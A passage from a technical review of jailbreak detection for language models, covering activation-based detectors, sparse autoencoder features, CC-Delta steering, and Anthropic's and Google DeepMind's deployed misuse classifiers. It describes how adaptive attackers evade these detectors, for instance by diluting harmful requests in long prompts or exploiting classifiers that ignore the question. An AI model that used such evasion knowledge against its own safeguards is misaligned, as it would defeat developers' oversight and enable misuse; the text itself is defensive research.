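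At this threshold, RTV flagged all 164 test prompts that Derya and Sunar had generated to beat JBShield. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 81%. At the 5% rate, a smaller fingerprint with only the five numbers from layer 18 caught 97.6% of the attacks, and one with only the three numbers for the last token caught 92.7%. But Derya and Sunar designed the fingerprint after studying attacks of this kind, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones.

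The nine published attacks are a better test, although there were only 50 examples of each. RTV caught every example of five types and 96% of jailbreaks that people had shared online. It caught 88% of the examples from GCG, 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites a request until it works. JBShield caught 98%, 97% and 77% of these last three types, but it had been given 30 examples of each type and was set up for the one being tested.

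### How RTV held up

Derya and Sunar then gave an attacker full knowledge of RTV, including its threshold, and the same limit of 600 rounds. The best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests. It used an average of 515 rounds per prompt, about 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. The attacker could get the model to comply about 95% of the time, but could rarely make the fingerprint look ordinary at the same time. The successful prompts needed only 181 rounds on average, so some requests seem easy to disguise, and a higher limit might not add many more successes.

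Derya and Sunar attribute this resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. To prevent a refusal, the attacker has to move the activations away from the refusal direction, and they argue that this makes the fingerprint less like a harmless prompt's. This seems inconsistent with their definition of the direction, which runs from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, so moving away from it should make a prompt look more harmless. The attacker may instead have struggled to match 15 related numbers at once.

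The 7% probably also understates what a well-informed attacker could do. RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts even though nobody had written them to evade it, and someone who knew RTV's weaknesses would start with prompts like those. Not every PAIR prompt gets the model to comply, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Derya and Sunar suggest that PAIR is hard to detect because its fluent prompts produce activations close to those of harmless ones. They tested only Llama-3-8B, and they left for later work the kind of attack that Bailey and colleagues had used to beat Mahalanobis detectors on raw activations. In that attack, the attacker can change the numbers that represent the input tokens, which allows more freedom than changing the text.

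### Four more detectors against a fully informed attacker

JBShield isn't an unusually weak case. In their June 2026 study of manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK), Zhang and Zhao's team adapted an attack to each of four other detectors:

- HiddenDetect measures the similarity between the last token's activations and a vector that represents refusals, such as answers that start with "Sorry". It does this at several layers.
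- SaP learns the boundaries of a safe region at one layer and flags prompts whose activations fall outside it.
- HSF trains a small classifier on the activations of the last few tokens at the final layer.
- GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how small changes to the model would affect its answer, and checks whether a prompt's gradients resemble those of known harmful prompts.

The team set each detector's threshold to give 5% false positives on 200 harmless prompts, then tested the detectors on 500 jailbreaks. The attacker could see all of the model's and the detector's internal values. The table gives the share of jailbreaks each detector caught, with MTK for comparison. The ordinary attack is GCG.

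| Detector | Ordinary attack, Llama-2 | Adaptive attack, Llama-2 | Adaptive attack, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

HiddenDetect's failure shows that using several layers isn't enough. If the detector adds up similarities to a known vector, an attacker can search for changes that lower the total.

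The team also estimated how often an attack would both evade the detector and obtain a harmful answer. For the four existing detectors, the estimates ranged from 48% to 78% on Llama-2 and from 81% to 92% on Vicuna. For MTK, they were 17% on Llama-2 and 13% on Vicuna. The team assumed that a detector misses successful and failed attempts equally often.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of an open model, since anyone can download it and compute the same activations. The assumption is more pessimistic for a company that keeps its model and probes private. That company still can't rely on secrecy, because prompts that an attacker develops on an open model sometimes work on closed ones too.

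### Harmless prompts with alarming words

The same study tested for false alarms on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a request for a recipe for a bomb-shaped cake. The team kept the thresholds it had set on ordinary harmless prompts. HSF flagged 32% of these alarming-sounding prompts and GradSafe flagged 9%. SelfDefend, which asks another language model to judge the prompt, flagged 55%.

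Zhang and Zhao's team report false positive rates for seven existing detectors. On harmless prompts that contain frightening words, four had rates more than twice as high as on ordinary prompts. HiddenDetect's rate rose only from 5% to 6%, and the other two did slightly better than on ordinary prompts. These results are more mixed than the general failure of existing detectors that the team describes. A detector that uses a refusal direction doesn't necessarily react to frightening words, though an informed attacker can still defeat it.

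MTK flagged only 2% of these prompts, but it had an advantage because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts came from the same collection as the test. When the team gave the other seven detectors similar examples, all produced fewer false alarms, but six also caught fewer jailbreaks. SaP's detection rate fell from 73% to 41%.

### Following a prompt's neighbours

MTK compares a new prompt's activations with those of stored prompts instead of with a fixed direction. It stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts at every layer. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt and averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless ones. The average is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, and 25.5 if the 20 nearest are harmful and the next ten are harmless.

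The result is one number per layer, or 32 for Llama-2. Harmless prompts tend to have low numbers at every layer. Jailbreaks tend to lie near harmful prompts at some layers and drift towards harmless ones at later layers. MTK detects this with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits data at random values and scores an example as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. MTK trains the forest only on harmless prompts.

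Across ten attacks and four models, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94 and the best score in 31 of 40 comparisons. Its detection rate drops sharply at lower false positive rates. It caught 93% of GCG attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

MTK resists adaptive attacks partly because it uses positions in a sorted list. A small change to a prompt usually doesn't change these positions, so the attacker can't calculate which change would help. The team instead aimed three attacks at smoother approximations of MTK's score. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 85% of the resulting prompts, and the highest estimate of how often a prompt both evaded MTK and succeeded as a jailbreak was 19%.

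However, an attacker doesn't need a smooth score, and none of the three attacks on MTK used random changes like those EvadeML made to PDFs. MTK also missed published jailbreaks in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, so evading it may take no optimisation.

### Whether jailbreaks have an internal feature in common

RTV and MTK can catch many types of jailbreak without jailbreak examples, but that doesn't prove that jailbreaks share a feature. Both detectors flag whatever differs from ordinary prompts, and two jailbreaks can be unusual in different ways. To show that jailbreaks share a feature, researchers would have to learn it from some types of attack and find that it also works on others.

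Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, ran such a test. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, collected 10,800 attempts in all, and ran them on five open models. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. They trained probes on the last token's activations, averaged over all layers, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, so they used a single direction, while others were small neural networks that could use more complicated patterns.

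On new examples of known methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Guessing would have given 50%, because half of the examples were successes. To test transfer, the researchers took the ten most successful methods and withheld one at a time. Average accuracy on the withheld method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Few probes exceeded 80%. All types of probe transferred better in a Mistral model that, according to the researchers, had no safety training.

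Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal features. The result is strong evidence against a universal direction for jailbreak success, but weaker evidence about detection. Their probes had to tell successful attacks from failed ones, and the harmful request couldn't help with that because every attempt contained one. A detector has to tell attacks from harmless prompts, so it could use the harmful request. The probes may also have learned to recognise jailbreak methods. On Llama-3.1, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so recognising the method would help predict success, but only for methods in the training data.

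When the researchers shifted a model's activations in the way a probe associated with success or failure, the model complied more or less often, which suggests that the probes had picked up more than coincidences. The effect was larger and more reliable with the non-linear probes. Cosine similarity to one direction can't capture non-linear patterns, which is one reason to consider a larger pool of candidate features, such as those from a sparse autoencoder.

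### Separating what a prompt asks from how it asks

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) look for what jailbreaks have in common at a more abstract level, treating a prompt as a goal plus a framing. The museum's caretaker and the visitor who claimed to have designed the hunt have the same goal, to learn where the treasure is, but frame their requests differently. If jailbreaks have framings that ordinary prompts lack, a detector could ignore the goal, so it would work for goals it had never seen.

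To separate goal from framing, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write prompts that combine the same goal with different framings and the same framing with different goals. Adding some blunt requests brought the total to 6,269 prompts. They then trained a small network to convert a model's activation into two shorter lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training rewards similar goal lists for prompts with the same goal and similar framing lists for prompts with the same framing. It also penalises overlap between the two lists and requires them to retain, together, enough information to reconstruct the original activation.

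The two lists only partly separate the goal from the framing. On Llama-3-8B, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal list and the framing for 18%. In the framing list, the framing accounted for 22% and the goal for 18%, so a list that is supposed to ignore the goal varies with it nearly as much as with the framing. Farzam and colleagues don't aim for complete separation, because some framings suit only some goals.

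FrameShield detects jailbreaks using only the framing list. It learns the main ways in which about 1,200 harmless framings vary, measures how much of a new framing these don't explain, and flags the prompt if the remainder exceeds the 95th percentile. On the researchers' own collection of prompts, a version that also selects the most informative layer was 74% to 94% accurate on eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield. On Llama-3-8B, the lead was only one percentage point. The network that produces the framing lists was trained on the same collection, which probably gave FrameShield an advantage.

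The accuracies in a second comparison, on the published jailbreaks that the collection grew from, don't show whether FrameShield or JBShield is the better detector, because the two were tested on different mixtures of prompts. On Mistral, FrameShield had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.64, while JBShield had 88% and 0.88. Those numbers are possible only if jailbreaks made up at most about 16% of FrameShield's test prompts and at least 40% of JBShield's.

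These results make it plausible that fluent jailbreaks like PAIR's, the type hardest for RTV and JBShield to detect, share a framing feature. But an attacker can change the framing more freely than any other part of a jailbreak, since the goal has to stay the same. Nobody wrote the test prompts to evade FrameShield. An attacker who knew about it could try framings closer to the harmless ones, perhaps by wording a request like a homework question. The defence would then depend on whether the model refuses harmful requests framed in such an ordinary way.

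## Sparse autoencoder features as misuse detectors

JBShield and RTV measure only one or two directions in a model's activations, which researchers calculate from labelled prompts. A sparse autoencoder gives defenders many more directions to choose from. It is a neural network that learns, without labels, to represent activations using a few features from a dictionary of thousands or even millions. Some of these features fire on recognisable things, such as mentions of dangerous pathogens, so a defender might be able to build a readable detector from a handful of them.

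### From an activation to a few active features

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an activation h into feature values z, and a decoder, which tries to recover h from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of learned constants. The function σ sets most feature values to zero, in the simplest version by replacing every negative number with zero. The decoder gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their values. One common way to train the network is to minimise

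|h − ĥ|² + λ(|z1| + |z2| + … + |zF|),

where F is the number of features. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction ĥ. The second is an L1 penalty on the feature values, which keeps most features inactive on any one input. One sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from 2024, has about 131,000 features, of which about 114 are active on an average token.

Suppose the museum chatbot's activations have two numbers, and a sparse autoencoder has learned three features: asking about the treasure, claiming a museum job and asking for a rhyme. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, subtracts 0.5, and replaces negative results with zero. A message with the activation (3, 0.2) has the feature values 2.5, 0 and 0, which the decoder turns back into (2.5, 0). The weak sign of a claimed job disappeared,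 and the value for the treasure is slightly too low.

### Selecting k features

To build a detector, the defender runs the encoder on labelled prompts and computes, for each feature i,

D_i = |average of z_i on harmful prompts − average of z_i on harmless prompts|.

The defender keeps the k features with the largest differences and trains a linear classifier on them. This selection method ignores overlap between features, as does ranking by mutual information.

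The usual alternative is a linear probe on the whole activation, which gives every number in h a weight. The probe is also faster because it multiplies the activation by only one list of weights, while each selected feature needs its own list.

A classifier with 16 selected features might generalise better than a probe with thousands of weights, because it is less able to fit accidental patterns. If those features also correspond to real concepts, the detector should keep working when the wording changes.

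### Harmful biology prompts

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published an early comparison in a note called *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they presented as preliminary. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, then tested them on other synthetic sets and one human-written set. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet.

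On the synthetic prompts, the feature classifier did about as well as the whole-activation probe, or slightly better, if it used each feature's highest value in the prompt. On the human set, which is probably closest to real traffic, the whole-activation probe did better. Features had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or converted into codes, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for the probe.

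Bricken and colleagues let an L1 penalty determine how many features their classifier used. Their decision trees give a better idea of how a small set performs. A tree five questions deep, which can use at most 31 features, did worse than the L1 classifier. They also drew a simplified tree that is easy to follow and has only three features, one of which fires on mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens.

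### A hundred other tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) suspected that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had compared their features with a weak alternative. Bricken and colleagues had also tried taking the highest value of each number in the raw activations across the prompt. Taking the highest value makes sense for a feature that is zero until it fires, but a single number in a raw activation usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that uses the whole activation and learns how much weight to give each token.

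Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods on 60 tasks with 128 features. Features beat whole-activation probes on 19.6% of the tasks when those probes used only the last token, but on only 8.7% when the better probe was also available. They couldn't check whether the choice of probe also explained the earlier result, because they had no access to Anthropic's biology prompts.

Their main experiment used 113 tasks on Gemma-2-9B, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. Few of these resemble misuse detection, but they test whether selected features have a general advantage. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, first with feature classifiers among the options and then without. Including feature classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. Larger feature sets did better, and they settled on 16 features for readability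 and 128 for performance.

Small sets of features should help most when training examples are scarce, because there is less data to rule out accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and found no meaningful advantage at any point, possibly because they penalised large weights in the whole-activation probe, which also limits how closely it can fit the training data.

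Selected features also often did worse than whole activations on unfamiliar data. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Anthropic found the opposite with translated prompts, but its classifier could use many features, some of which may have responded to the same subject in several languages.

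### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested misuse detection more directly. They trained detectors to recognise harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model would have refused it.

The researchers added jailbreak text to some harmful prompts. They also put harmful text inside harmless requests, such as requests to count the words in a passage, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by spotting alarming content. The training set had 4,046 examples, with four jailbreaks and two kinds of harmless request. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 examples from different collections, with two other jailbreaks and two other kinds of harmless request.

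The whole-activation probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The results for selected features depended on their number:

- A single feature couldn't fit even the training data. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat conversations helped, and the best single feature then came close to the probe in some cases.
- With five or more features, most of the gap closed.
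- With about 20 features, the detector fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind. It did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar set.

Smith and colleagues tried sets of up to 50 features, chosen either by average difference or by L1 regularisation, and the two methods gave similar results. They had expected small sets to have an advantage on unfamiliar jailbreaks, but the small sets did worse on them. Partly because of these results, the team deprioritised research on sparse autoencoders.

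The probe's near-perfect score probably overstates how well it would do in practice. The test withheld only two jailbreaks, and at least one of them was a role play, like several in the training set. In Fomin's harder test, which withheld entire data sets, a classifier on sparse autoencoder features had an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for the whole-activation probe. The whole-activation probe therefore still did better, although neither method did well enough to rely on.

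### Where the information goes

A sparse autoencoder loses some information even if the detector uses every feature. Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training a probe on the reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation. The score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the lost information matters more for detecting attacks that the defender has not seen.

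Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features failed to reconstruct. Surprisingly, it did about as well as a classifier trained on the features. They suggest that the L1 penalty makes feature values too small, which leaves part of each feature in the error. In the museum example, the error is (0.5, 0.2), which still indicates that the message is about the treasure.

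Reducing this error may not be enough to produce good detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in the newer ones.

The dictionary may also lack the concept the defender needs. Training rewards features that help reconstruct many activations, and Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe-SAIL* that safety rarely comes up. Bricken and colleagues got better results on most of their test sets by training the sparse autoencoder on extra biology text. But Smith and colleagues found no significant difference when they added their detectors' training prompts to the autoencoder's training data.

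Sometimes the dictionary spreads one concept over many features. For example, a general feature can stop firing on cases that have their own, more specific feature. Researchers call this feature absorption. In the museum, a feature for claiming a museum job might fire on guards and guides but not on caretakers, because "caretaker" has its own feature. A detector that kept only the general feature would miss the man who says he has to dust the treasure.

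Harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model. Smith and colleagues had assumed that it combines a few simpler concepts, such as danger and violence. They now think it may be too vague to break down this way and may depend on the judgement of whoever labels the prompts. But the whole-activation probe learned those labels well enough to apply them to unfamiliar prompts, so the labels can't be arbitrary.

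Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such tests reveal little about sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better detectors if an algorithm selects features only because they separate the training examples. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones to keep. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggests the features don't match the right concepts.

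Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to what Marks proposes, but used a language model instead of a person to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On a third task, they concluded that the classifier needed all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the original drop on unfamiliar data, so irrelevant features were not the main problem. This is weak evidence against Marks's suggestion because it comes from only three tasks.

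### Finding faults in the training data

Readable features have been more useful for checking training data. In an early version of DeepMind's experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions, so a detector could have learned to treat any question as safe. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final detectors. Removing them probably made the whole-activation probe look better too.

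Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human-written and machine-written text. The best feature fired mainly on punctuation, because the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop. However, they could also find this fault without a sparse autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe on a large body of text and looking at where it scored highest. Features save work here mainly because public tools already describe many of them.

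Attackers can also use this information. Bricken and colleagues found that their classifiers had learned to associate a certain writing style with harmless prompts. They used this to alter 300 harmful prompts in three ways each, and both the feature classifier and the whole-activation probe rated almost all of the 900 results as harmless. An attack based on the raw activations was much less effective, so the features had made it easier to find a weakness that both detectors shared.

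### Detectors since 2025

A few later systems use sparse autoencoder features to detect attacks. *ConceptGuard* (2025) first discards features that appear to be junk, partly by checking the variety of words that activate each one. It then trains a linear classifier on the rest and blocks a prompt if its score is above zero. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that process images as well as text. It reports that features trained only to reconstruct activations also carry signs of an attack.

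No study from 2026 appears to have tested a detector built on a few selected features against attackers who adapt to it. The closest is *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which inserts sparse autoencoders into models and attacks the modified models with full access, including to the features. Jailbreaks succeeded up to five times less often than against the unmodified models. But the inserted autoencoders change the model's computation and don't flag inputs, so the result doesn't show how well a detector would resist adaptive attacks.

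There is little reason to expect a detector built on a few sparse autoencoder features to do better than other activation-based detectors. JBShield failed when attackers suppressed one of its two signals, and a detector with five features might not keep working after losing many more than that.

### Changing the model's behaviour instead

In February 2026, researchers at Apple and ETH Zurich used these features to counter jailbreaks without detecting them. The method in Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, is called CC-Delta. It changes the model's activations on every prompt, to make harmful answers less likely:

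1. Take a harmful request and a jailbreak that contains the same request word for word. Average each feature over the words of the request in both versions, and subtract the jailbreak's average from the plain request's.
2. Do this for about 2,000 pairs, and keep the features that shift consistently in one direction.
3. Rank these by the size of their median shift divided by its standard deviation, and select the top n.
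4. Whenever the model processes a prompt, add a multiple of the average shift to each selected feature.

The last step moves activations back towards those of the plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the whole change amounts to

new activation = h + v,

where v is the same vector for every prompt. The sparse autoencoder is needed to choose v but not to apply it.

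CC-Delta has no false positive rate because it never flags anything, but it may make the model's answers worse for everyone. Assogba and colleagues measured this effect with tests of knowledge, fluency and instruction following, and limited how many points the model could lose on each test. The table shows safety scores under PAIR with up to 20 rewrites per request, where 100 means no harmful help. The alternative computes a similar shift from whole activations.

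| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, 10-point limit | Whole activations, 10-point limit | CC-Delta, 25-point limit | Whole activations, 25-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 67.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 21.8 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 21.1 | 62.9 | 27.5 |

Selecting features therefore worked better here than using whole activations, unlike in most of the detection studies. It also worked on types of jailbreak the researchers had left out when choosing the features. But good protection often took tens to hundreds of features and made the model noticeably worse at following instructions. PAIR responds only to the model's answers, so the test doesn't show what an attacker who knew the design of CC-Delta could do.

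OpenAI's moderation service, an ordinary filter, did better than CC-Delta when the limit was ten points. On the twelve other jailbreaks in the study, running the filter on the prompts raised safety scores by 15 to 28 points, while CC-Delta raised them by 7 to 17. The filter did better on all four models, and under PAIR as well. This comparison favours the filter because the researchers didn't count the harmless prompts it would block. CC-Delta could reach higher safety scores than the filter, but only by making the model's other answers worse.

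On Llama-3.1-8B, all of the top 25 features that CC-Delta selected were weaker when the request was inside a jailbreak, and only six of them fired there at all. A detector that learned to recognise harmful requests by these features would miss many of the same requests when they were inside a jailbreak. The features were also hard to understand. The highest-ranked one fired on text about free speech and freedom of assembly, which might be relevant, but the public description of the fourth was "references to health-conscious beverage options".

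## Deployed misuse classifiers under sustained attack

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built misuse detectors for their own commercial models and published how well those detectors held up under attack. Both companies have to screen heavy traffic using little compute. Their detectors are language models, probes with thousands of weights, or a combination of the two, and none relies on a small set of features.

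### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which targets universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. It focuses on these because a novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell whether an answer was correct, so a single answer would be of little use.

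Training starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain English. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers turn the list into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
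2. Programs translate and reword these examples and put some of them into known types of jailbreak.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks.
4. The researchers add harmless questions and answers from contractors to keep false positives down.

The museum with the treasure hunt could write a rule forbidding any answer that lets a visitor work out the room. A language model could then write rhymes, riddles and lists that reveal the room, before any visitor tried them.

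The system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

### Thousands of hours of attempts

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to that model's. One apparent success relied on a fault in the surrounding software, which kept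 sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions would, so Sharma and colleagues trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. They tested it automatically on types of jailbreak left out of its training. According to Kumari, the attack success rate on 10,000 jailbreak prompts fell from 86% to 4.4%. The practical version raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attack are evidence about the prototype's robustness, not that of the later version with the low refusal rate.

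### Reading the answer together with the question

Anthropic later had people attack a system of the same design, and this time they found universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find.

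One weakness was that the output classifier did not receive the question. If a visitor asks the museum's chatbot whether the treasure is in the dinosaur hall and the chatbot answers "yes", a classifier that reads only the answer cannot detect that it reveals the treasure's location.

Attacks that exploited such gaps often made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who uses these methods is therefore likely to get less accurate instructions. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that people could find others that reduce accuracy less.

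Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then, as the model writes its answer, reads that answer in the context of the whole conversation. Attackers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, about half the earlier rate. Only one of the two produced answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. But the counts are small, and if the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run.

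### A cheap check before an expensive one

A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap detector on all traffic and an expensive one only on what the cheap detector finds suspicious. The cheap detector doesn't block anything itself, so it can be oversensitive without annoying users. If the first detector costs c1 per request, the second costs c2, and the first passes on a share e of requests, the average cost is

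c1 + e × c2.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage detector was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second-stage detector, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second detector on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of this, so reducing the second stage's compute would have saved little more.

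Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the lightweight language model with a linear probe, which reuses activations that the protected model has already computed. They calculate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token.

The probe has to score every token, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Suppose two visitors both start by asking where the café is, and one of them goes on to trick the chatbot into revealing the treasure. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm during the question about the café, since the same words appear once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging scores over 16 tokens and giving position t in the exchange the weight

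w_t = e^(z_t) / (e^(z_16) + e^(z_17) + … + e^(z_T)),

where z_t is the averaged score at that position and T is the length of the exchange. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −4 for the café and 2 for the trick, their weights would be about 0.25% and 99.75%. The probe can then rate the café question as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the passage that looks most suspicious, which is where the detector would wrongly cut off the answer.

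The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts they had not used for training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of harmless chatbot prompts, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time. They succeeded more often when the probe used fewer layers, so adding measurements made this detector more robust. The probe stopped attacks nearly as well as the more computationally intensive classifier but flagged more harmless science questions. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone because the detectors tended to make different mistakes.

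In the final system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier, and the decision depends on

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The cascade can't catch an attack that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold, because the attack never reaches the classifier. Anthropic set that threshold low enough to send about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, so an attack has to score no higher than about 94% of ordinary exchanges do to evade the first stage.

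### One success in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", which scores requests without affecting users. The table compares it with the earlier designs. Costs are relative to the first row.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
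| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well established. The final system would refuse about 5,000 requests a day on a service that receives ten million. Some of those would be real attacks, so its false positive rate is at most 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but their own version of that older design flagged only 0.073% of requests. The two systems before the final one flagged a slightly smaller share than it did.

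The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. That vulnerability didn't get the system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. Attackers found vulnerabilities at a lower rate than in the other three systems, but if the final system were only as robust as the oldest design, a result this good would occur about 15% of the time. The attempts also weren't independent, since one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea.

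The absence of a universal jailbreak in such a test may also reflect the participants' limits more than the system's robustness. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme did, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Why long prompts defeated simple probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check only the prompt.

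Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several large software projects. Training on such prompts takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained most of their probes on short ones. They then tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or between large amounts of harmless code.

The simplest probe gives each token a score s and takes the average:

score = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n.

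If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as for the code alone. The probe that averages token scores this way missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

An attention probe learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter. But even if each harmful token gets a thousand times the weight of a token of code, the 100 harmful tokens make up only 10% of the total weight. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

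A third design, MultiMax, keeps only the highest token score, or adds up the highest values of several scores. Adding harmless text can't lower the highest score, but a longer prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. MultiMax missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. A version with 20 scores flagged 82% of them.

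As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. A harmful request fills several windows completely, however long the prompt is, and a single odd token usually has less influence than it would on a plain maximum over tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
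|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
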